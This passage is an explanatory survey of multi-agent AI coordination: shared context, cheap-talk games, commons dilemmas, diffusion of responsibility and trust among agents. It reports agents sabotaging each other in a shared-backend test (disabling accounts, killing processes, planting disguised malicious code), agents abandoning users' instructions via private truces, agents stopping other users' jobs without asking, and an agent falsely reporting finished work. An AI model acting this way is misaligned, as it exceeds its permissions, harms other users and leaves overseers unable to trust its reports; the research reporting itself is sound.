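- **Commitment (32%):** an agent didn't keep a promise. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing.
- **Communication (26%):** agents failed to exchange what they needed. One asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

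The channel had worked in all three examples. The pairs that succeeded didn't need long messages. In one pair, an agent said it would change lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner said it would add code after line 84. In a file of 1,000 lines, two line numbers take about 20 bits to encode.

A richer channel could still help with some of these failures. Khatua and colleagues suggest screen sharing, and an agent that could see its partner's code might have noticed the missing check. Screen sharing would be less useful to an agent that already ignores its partner's plans. The sample of 50 is small, and the three causes are the researchers' judgments.

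MAST, a classification that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Misalignment here includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Khatua and colleagues note that such failures occur even when developers impose roles and workflows on the agents.

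### Avoiding the need for shared context

Some tasks need little shared context. In the search for software flaws described earlier, 45 agents could work side by side because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that missed a flaw didn't undermine anyone else's work. The parts of a large program depend on each other much more, so Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. The changes agents proposed took effect only once merged into the common version.

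| Model | Proposed changes | Shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Mostly left unmerged | Agents worked on the same files |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Mostly merged | Most agents kept their files almost entirely to themselves |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mostly merged | Agents shared files more than the other successful teams did |

In teams of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

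Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by hardly working together, much like units of a firm that keep their own codes. This approach is sensible when the parts of a program interact in only a few places, but it works less well when a feature affects the whole program. Sonnet 5 is the best evidence so far that newer models can also handle shared files.

However, a merged change isn't necessarily good. All the games ran at speeds that didn't suit human players, had confusing interfaces and were hard to learn. Anthropic says that models have poor taste in this area and still need a lot of human direction. Telling agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference to the results.

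### Share everything, or keep agents apart?

Engineers who build multi-agent systems have disagreed about how much context agents should share. In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan advised developers to share full traces instead of individual messages. A trace is the record of everything an agent has read, decided and done.

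In Yan's example, agents build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. If one agent builds the background and another builds the bird, the two parts may not fit together. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* emphasizes that giving both agents the full task doesn't solve this. Each agent still makes choices that the task doesn't specify, such as the drawing style, and can't see the other's choices. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a conversation with Yan, compares the problem to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost at each step.

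The day after Yan's essay appeared, Anthropic described a research system that did use several agents. Claude Opus 4 led a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, which searched for information in parallel. On Anthropic's own research test, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, so some of the improvement may have come from using more tokens.

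The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* explains that agents can read in parallel more easily than they can write. Two agents that read the same web page waste some effort, but if they write code based on different assumptions, someone has to reconcile it. Anthropic's subagents mostly did research, and the system wrote up the findings separately.

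Cognition changed its advice in 2026. In March, *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a coordinator that divides a large task among separate agents. Each agent starts without the others' history so that it can concentrate on its own part, while the coordinator can read all their traces. The suggested uses, such as testing each page of a website, have parts that hardly depend on each other. In April, Yan set out a new position, which Cognition summarises on its website as "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In other words, several agents can advise or check, but only one makes the changes.

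ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Cognition now has a separate agent review Devin's code and deliberately withholds the trace of the agent that wrote it. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question assumptions that the writer took for granted, and it doesn't have to deal with hours of irrelevant history. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition doesn't compare this with a reviewer that has read the whole trace, so the figures show that reviewing is useful but not that withholding the trace is better.

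The writer, however, uses its own context to decide which of the reviewer's criticisms to accept, because some may contradict the user's instructions or go beyond the task. Context is therefore useful at this stage, though it may be harmful at another.

Cognition still calls unstructured swarms of agents "mostly a distraction". It has not worked out how one subagent should announce a discovery that affects the others' work, or how to pass on context without overwhelming the receiver. Even so, it continues to give agents longer tasks. In November 2026 it launched Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, as Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*.

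### When copying the context is enough

Sharing a full trace also uses bandwidth, so someone could argue that a lack of shared context is really a lack of bandwidth. If agents could send each other everything they know, they wouldn't need codes or summaries.

Traces contain little data, though, and a gigabit link delivers a trace thousands of times faster than the receiver can read it, as with ordinary messages. Agents that don't share their traces today usually lack access to them or have too little room for them in their context windows, and a faster link wouldn't solve either problem.

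Copying an agent's trace works well when the receiver is another copy of the same model, the trace fits in the context window, and the first agent then stops. The receiver can continue with the same information and much the same habits. Copying can also work when several agents each hold a few facts. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, groups often chose wrongly because they didn't use facts that only one member held, but a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups would have done better to send everything to one agent and let it decide.

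If both agents keep working, the copy soon goes out of date. Two agents may begin with identical traces and choose different drawing styles a minute later. They could keep sending each other everything they write, but at 100 tokens a second each, their combined output would fill a million-token window in about 83 minutes. Fifty agents would fill it in 200 seconds, and an agent that reads 5,000 tokens a second would have to spend nearly all its time reading the others' output.

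Agents can share only what others are likely to need. *An Accidental Blackboard*, an article from September 2026 on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes a project in which agents worked from one specification with numbered sections. Each agent kept a plan in the code repository, linked to sections of the specification. The developers told the agents to save their work and fetch everyone else's often, mainly to catch errors early, but this also let the agents see each other's progress. Section numbers are an efficient code here because every agent can look them up in the same specification.

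Copying also works less well between different models, which may draw different conclusions from the same text. In the maze experiments, pairs of identical models had about 40% lower odds of disagreeing than mixed pairs. Exchanging internal states is harder still because it requires a trained translator between each pair of models.

When Cognition let its fast but weaker model, SWE-1.5, consult Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-1.5 often couldn't tell when it needed help or what to ask. Sending its full context was a good way of asking, but even that could omit something essential, such as a file SWE-1.5 had never opened. Sonnet's best reply was then to tell it to read the file and ask again. Pairing Claude with GPT models worked better, because both were strong and the task was mainly to decide which was better suited to each piece of work.

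## What agents tell each other when their goals differ

Agents that understand each other perfectly can still learn little from each other if one of them gains by misleading the other. The receiver of such messages, known as cheap talk, has to allow for what the sender wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the limit on how much information these messages can carry depends on how far the agents' goals differ, however wide the channel is.

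### How much a biased sender can convey

In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender who knows something sends one message to a receiver, who then acts. Suppose a worker agent knows what share of a computing cluster its job needs, and an allocator decides what share to give it. The need, ω, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The allocator wants to give exactly ω, but the worker would like slightly more, ω + b. If the worker gets a share a, the payoffs are

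allocator: −(a − ω)²

worker: −(a − ω − b)²

Let b be 1/20, so a worker that needs 40% of the cluster would like 45%. If the allocator believed the worker's exact report, the worker would report 45%. An allocator that expected this would subtract 5 points, and the worker would then have a reason to report 50%. The allocator therefore can't rely on exact reports.

The allocator can rely on vaguer messages. Suppose the worker says only "low", "medium" or "high", and the allocator gives it the middle of the range the word covers. To exaggerate, the worker has to claim the next category up, which usually gets it far more than it wants.

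This works only if a worker whose need lies exactly on a boundary has no preference between the two words. Let the lower range run from s to t and the upper one from t to u. The allocator gives (s + t)/2 for the lower word and (t + u)/2 for the upper one. A worker at t wants t + b, which must lie halfway between them:

t + b = ½ [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

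so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges, their lengths add up to 1, which makes the first one

[1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

The length of the first range has to be positive. With b = 1/20, it is 0.133 for three ranges and negative for four, so three is the maximum. The three ranges are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 long, with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467.

| Message | The worker's need | Share it gets |
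|---|---|---|
| Low | up to 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 13.3% to 46.7% | 30% |
| High | over 46.7% | 73.3% |

A worker that needs 40% and wants 45% says "medium" because that word gets it 30%, which is 15 points too little, while the next word up would get it 73.3%, which is 28 points too much. The three words are not equally likely, and a message carries about 1.4 bits on average, less than a tenth of what a single token can carry.

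| Gap between the goals (b) | Most messages possible | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.6 bits |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.4 bits |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.8 bits |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

When b reaches 1/4, even two ranges no longer fit. The allocator then ignores whatever the worker says and gives it half the cluster.

The worker loses from this too. Averaged over all possible needs, its loss is 0.018 with three messages, but would be 0.0025 if it always told the exact truth and the allocator believed it. It would gain by committing to honesty in advance, but once it knows its need, it always does better by overstating it slightly. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof of the general theorem, which still holds.

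### What the game leaves out

The game has one sender and one message, and the two agents never meet again. Real agents often have more evidence about whether a message is true. An allocator that hears from two workers with the same information can compare their reports, and one that deals with the same worker every day can remember whether that worker exaggerated. Longer conversations can also help. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart showed in 2003 that several rounds of cheap talk can lead to outcomes that a single message can't.

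The worker also can't prove anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with games in which agents can withhold information but not lie. In those games, a worker with a large need would show its evidence, and the allocator would take silence as a sign that the need was small.

Even within the game, a channel that sometimes replaces a message with a random one can produce better results than a perfect channel.

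Language models don't yet play this game as the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model saw the true number, the gap b and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The models mostly announced the true number plus b. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they stated were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver that knows b can subtract it, so the messages conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

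Some of the models could be strategically vague. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. But the models would have gained nothing from vagueness, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the sender's own messages, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. The experiment therefore doesn't show how honest these models would be if they could gain by misleading the receiver.

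### When one word is enough

Cheap talk works much better when the agents' interests mostly agree. In a stag hunt, each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes everyone. In one four-player version, each player gets 10 if all four hunt the stag. A player that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and one that hunts the stag gets nothing unless the other three do too. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others join is at least 30%. If they decide independently, each has to be about 67% likely to join.

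One word can give agents the confidence to hunt stag, and a choice between stag and hare takes only one bit. An agent that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by saying "stag" and the others have little reason to suspect a lie. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested groups of four different models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each agent could broadcast one word before acting.

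The same channel does harm if one agent has different goals. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had one of the four players always say "stag" but hunt hare. A stag hunt could then never succeed, but the other three still hunted the stag half the time. They averaged 1.5 points per round but would have earned 3 by ignoring the messages and hunting hare.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see. When agents were told that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the same limit applied but the instructions didn't mention it, all four cooperated in every round. Both groups had the same limit, so the limit itself can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the warning made agents worry about the player whose messages they couldn't see, though the instructions without the warning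 also left out the number of players.

Messages can help even when they contain little information for the partner. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, in four games of ten rounds each. Without messages, agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. Exchanging one sentence before each round reduced this to 18.9% and raised average payoffs in all four games, including ones where interests conflict. But without messages, two of the four models had mostly alternated between actions from round to round, even when one action was always better, so much of the gain may come from fixing a habit that stronger models don't have.

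### Overfishing and free riding

Many conflicts between agents concern a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. From a full lake, the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. Each agent chooses its catch privately, and then they all see the catches and talk.

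Most of the 15 models collapsed the resource within a few months, although they could talk freely. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios. But when the researchers removed communication, overuse by the four most successful models rose by 22%. More than half of what the models said was negotiation, often about a catch limit.

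The weaker models' problem was working out what would happen next. When Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, survival rose by four months on average. All these models are old now, and better reasoning may not be enough by itself. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, mostly newer, on a similar problem. Some, such as o4-mini, answered nearly all the questions in several reasoning tests correctly but still used up the resource sooner than others.

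An agent that understands the consequences may still take too much, or contribute too little. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose each of n members chooses an effort e, which adds e to the team's output but costs that member e²/2. The team does best if everyone chooses 1. But if the members split the output equally, each gets only e/n back from its own effort, so it maximizes

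e/n − e²/2

by choosing e = 1/n. In a team of four, everyone makes a quarter of the best effort, and the team ends up with 44% of the surplus it could have had. Holmström showed that no way of sharing out the whole output solves this if members can see only the total.

An agent with a limited token budget and a user of its own gives something up when it works for the group, even though language models don't get tired. Messages don't change each member's 1/n share of the result, so all the members can promise full effort and each can still do better by holding back.

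Madmoun and Lahlou tested this directly with a game in which four agents put tokens into a pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally, and agents can then pay to punish each other.

| Multiplier | What a contributor gets back per token | Contributions, without and with talk | Average payoff, without and with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 48% and 71% | 184 and 128 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 55% and 100% | 458 and 480 |

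With a multiplier of 1.6, an agent loses 0.6 of every token it contributes. Talking raised contributions but lowered payoffs by almost a third, because agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With the same communication channel but a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back every token it contributes, so there is no longer any conflict, and talking produced full cooperation.

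### When checking is nobody's job

Agents can neglect a shared goal even if none of them gains by it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

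A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so these results don't show that stronger models make better or worse teams.

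In the basic team, the programmers couldn't message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the effect of giving them a channel with that of other changes. The table shows each change's average gain over the basic team on the sepsis task.

| Change | More sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Document setting out the safety goals | 15.2 points |
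| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points |
| A single agent in place of the team | 24.1 points |

Naming a lead helped about twice as much as opening a communication channel. The lead had authority to change anyone's code and was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

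Judging by the agents' transcripts, teams did worse because they tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed less harm as a result, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility. It differs from Holmström's free riding because the programmers weren't saving effort for themselves. Each kept to its assigned module, which is usually what a user wants, and no module covered the safety of the whole program. The three behaviors explained less of the gap on the recommender task, and the researchers tested models from only one company.

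### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, which is one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has their own agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code or a group order. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result.

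| Setting and model | One agent for all | One each, with messages | One each, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 70% | 81% |

A channel helped agents a lot in sharing the computing budget, but it closed less than half of the gap to the coordinator. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, though they could still communicate indirectly by reading shared patient notes.

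The agents failed differently in each setting. In the computing-budget setting, many did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own, and telling it to rank everyone's work by value, raised the performance of four- and eight-agent Claude teams above the coordinator's.

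In the group orders, one user made a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the request. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. Allowing only a lead to check out barely helped, with 47% succeeding. A faster link wouldn't have helped, because the messages had already arrived.

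These comparisons don't isolate the effect of conflicting goals. The coordinator also has all the requests in one context and makes every decision itself, so part of its advantage comes from better information. At the clinic, though, agents often didn't make a booking even when they had the information they needed. When a patient's details came in over several calls, the agent handling the patient had all the relevant facts in 57% of the cases Opus 5 teams missed. More explicit instructions about urgent bookings raised the teams' overall success from 70.5% to 95.3%.

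### Three agents and one backend

Users can also give agents instructions that can't all be carried out. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same backend, the server side of an application, in a different programming language. The backend ran on a machine all three could reach, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model tested.

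All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's script would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds, apart from conflicts that never settled:

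- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents of every model could communicate in the same way, by leaving each other files or notes attached to code changes, and they had little information to convey. If there were 32 possible languages, an agent would need only five bits to state which one it had been told to use.

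In successful episodes, the agents interpreted the conflict differently. They realised that the others had different instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised for the sabotage, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Anthropic suspects that two traits matter: thinking about how others see the situation and will react, and having the judgment to stop and ask. This is plausible, but the models differ in many ways, and the test didn't vary these traits separately.

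General ability doesn't seem to be enough. More capable models could use force sooner, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked the others out before making peace. The 98% therefore includes truces that followed a successful attack.

Agents may also reach a truce without consulting their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the backend ran best. The Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers then conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for. The agents could not follow everyone's instructions, but they could have let the users choose which to follow.

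### When more bargaining leads to better deals

Faster links can help agents find better deals by letting them exchange more offers. This works when there is a deal that everyone prefers to no deal, the agents need several rounds to find it, and they would otherwise run out of time.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested a problem that meets the first two conditions. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. The table shows how often groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents got stuck.

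| Before each move | Groups that got stuck |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| No messages, but a rule for which fork to take first | 0% |

One round barely helped, probably because all the agents announced their plans at the same time and could not adjust them. Three rounds let them adjust. With only 20 to 30 runs per row, the difference between three rounds and five could be due to chance.

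A faster link helps only if it lets the agents fit in more rounds. Shorter offers would help more, because the agents spend most of their time writing them. The 1,000-token offers described earlier take ten seconds each to write, so two agents can make six in a minute. If they cut each offer to 20 tokens, they could make 300, ignoring the time they need to read and think.

A good rule can also replace bargaining, as the last row of the table shows. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine Gemini agents shared a resource. On average, they completed 5.0 of eight jobs without a number to guide them, 5.5 when all nine had the same number, and 7.3 when each had a different one.

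Models that send more messages don't necessarily perform better. Of four models compared in *AgentWorld* (2026), a set of collaborative tasks, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages and came third, while DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest and came last.

More offers may not be enough when agents have private information, because each has a reason to misstate what a deal is worth to it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no bargaining procedure, however many rounds it has, can guarantee that a buyer and a seller trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises them.

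Agents can also find the best deal immediately but have no reason to keep it. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each agent gets 1 more point by defecting, however many promises to cooperate they exchange. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all six recent models they tested consistently defected in one-off games of this kind.

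Binding promises change those payoffs, and repeated interaction can too, as it did for the sellers that kept prices high by watching each other. But in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, repetition worked much less well when agents kept changing partners. Repetition can also fail between familiar partners. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk, they all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lowered everyone's rewards.

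## Trust and the cost of checking

An agent can usually make a claim much faster than its partner can check it. "All tests pass" is 14 characters, or 112 bits, so a gigabit link could carry almost nine million such messages a second. If the tests take five minutes to run, an agent that reruns them can check only twelve of those messages an hour, so a faster link would only add to the messages waiting to be checked.

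The receiver of a message may need to know who sent it, whether it is true, and whether the sender will keep any promise it contains. The sender's identity is by far the easiest to check. Some agents on the OpenAI message board used digital signatures for this. A signature adds about 500 bits to a message and takes well under a millisecond to verify. But it shows only that the sender holds a particular key, so a known sender can still lie or be mistaken.

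Language models sometimes treat another agent's identity as evidence of accuracy. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models followed a majority that was wrong. The rate was 13.3% when the models had no information about the other agents and 23.5% when the majority carried a safety credential. Adding one agent that gave the right answer but had no credential raised the rate to 35.8%.

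### When many reports count as one

Agents can check whether a claim is true by comparing several reports. Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If the five sources are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single source, and adding more copies doesn't help.

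The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still fail to be independent, because they may rely on the same misleading evidence or share a way of thinking. Stopping agents from communicating therefore doesn't make their errors independent.

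Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real models fall short. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

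Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, while five with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8. Using better models may not make the errors more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

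However, more accurate models also make fewer errors, which can matter more. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% if their errors were independent, but 4.2% if the correlation between their errors were 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving each checker's error rate instead lowers it to 2.0%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found that reducing the correlation helped little when they used the internal states of 15 open models to judge claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only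 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose slightly.

A group of models may contain the right answer and still not choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question usually picked the same wrong option. How often models fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found no question, out of 130 in graduate-level science, that all 52 models got wrong, but a team would still have to work out which of its members to believe.

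An agreement protocol can let a group of at least 3f + 1 agents settle on one value even if f of them lie, but that value may be wrong if the honest agents share a mistake. Agents learn more by gathering different evidence, for example when one reruns a test while another reads the code, than by exchanging more opinions about the same log.

### One liar or one witness

In August 2026, Anthropic reported two tests of whom Claude models believe. In the first, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report, but nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable.

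As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. The listener didn't need extra messages to do well. One of Anthropic's comparison strategies ignored a scout after two others had contradicted it.

In the second test mentioned earlier, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were each known to only one member. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the other groups 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance because the shared facts favoured the wrong option.

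*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studied the same problem with 15 models and 65 tasks. In one task, agents had to choose where to evacuate people. One agent knew that the river was just below a bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. More rounds of discussion didn't fix this, and larger groups did worse, but giving the discussion a simple structure helped substantially. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

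Making agents more or less suspicious in general can't fix both of Anthropic's problems. Suppose three reports agree and a fourth contradicts them. The fourth may come from a liar, as in the scout test, or from the only agent that knows the decisive fact. An agent that gives less weight to lone reports will reject more lies but also ignore more accurate reports, and giving them more weight has the opposite effect.

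In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), Grok-4.5 was the best model at piecing together scattered facts when every agent was honest, and the worst when one of them lied. With a liar present, the share of runs in which most of its agents found the truth fell by 79 percentage points. Across the experiment, about 85% of the damage appeared as soon as the agents heard each other's testimony, and further discussion didn't repair it.

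In *Four Bridges* (2026), the harm came from too much doubt. One agent knew which room was deadly, and in 79 runs it honestly warned the others. In those runs, agents that voiced doubts about the warnings entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. Some of the newest models were among the most doubtful, with Claude Opus 5 voicing doubts 84% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 65%. The doubts may not have caused all the bad choices, but few of the doubters had already been assigned to the deadly room when the first warning came.

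Agents could do better by trusting some sources more than others. *Epistemic Context Learning*, a study from January 2026, gave models a history of four peers' earlier answers. Most models identified the most reliable peer over 90% of the time on a broad test of knowledge, and models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85% on harder science questions. This approach requires someone to maintain the record and each peer to keep the same identity. A dishonest peer could also build up a good record before lying about something important.

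### Promises without proof

A track record is also one of the main reasons people keep promises. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, describe informal agreements that hold because breaking them would cost the parties future benefits. Economists call these relational contracts. Let C be what an agent earns in each period while it keeps its promise, D what it earns in the period when it breaks it, and P what it earns in each later period, once its partner has stopped cooperating. Keeping the promise pays if

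r < (C − P) / (D − C)

where r is the rate at which the agent discounts the next period, including the chance that the relationship ends. If C is 1, D is 2 and P is 0, r has to be below 1. An agent with no other reason to discount the future should then keep its promise as long as the relationship is more likely than not to continue after each period. If breaking the promise would earn 11, the chance of continuing has to be above 91%.

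Faster links make promises between agents safer only if the partner also detects cheating sooner. Agents that trade a hundred times a day have more future business to lose than agents that trade once. But if it takes a day to find out whether a job was done properly, a dishonest agent can cheat on all hundred jobs before its partner notices. Its gain from cheating and its later losses both grow a hundredfold, so the condition for keeping the promise stays the same.

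An agent can save effort by checking a random sample of its partner's work. If cheating on a job gains the partner $1 and getting caught costs it $50 in lost business, the partner has reason to be honest once the agent checks more than 2% of jobs. This works only if the partner has something to lose. Anthropic points out that agents today enter a market with no reputation, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers them. An operator can also shut down a distrusted agent and start a copy under a new name, so a reputation may need to belong to the operator.

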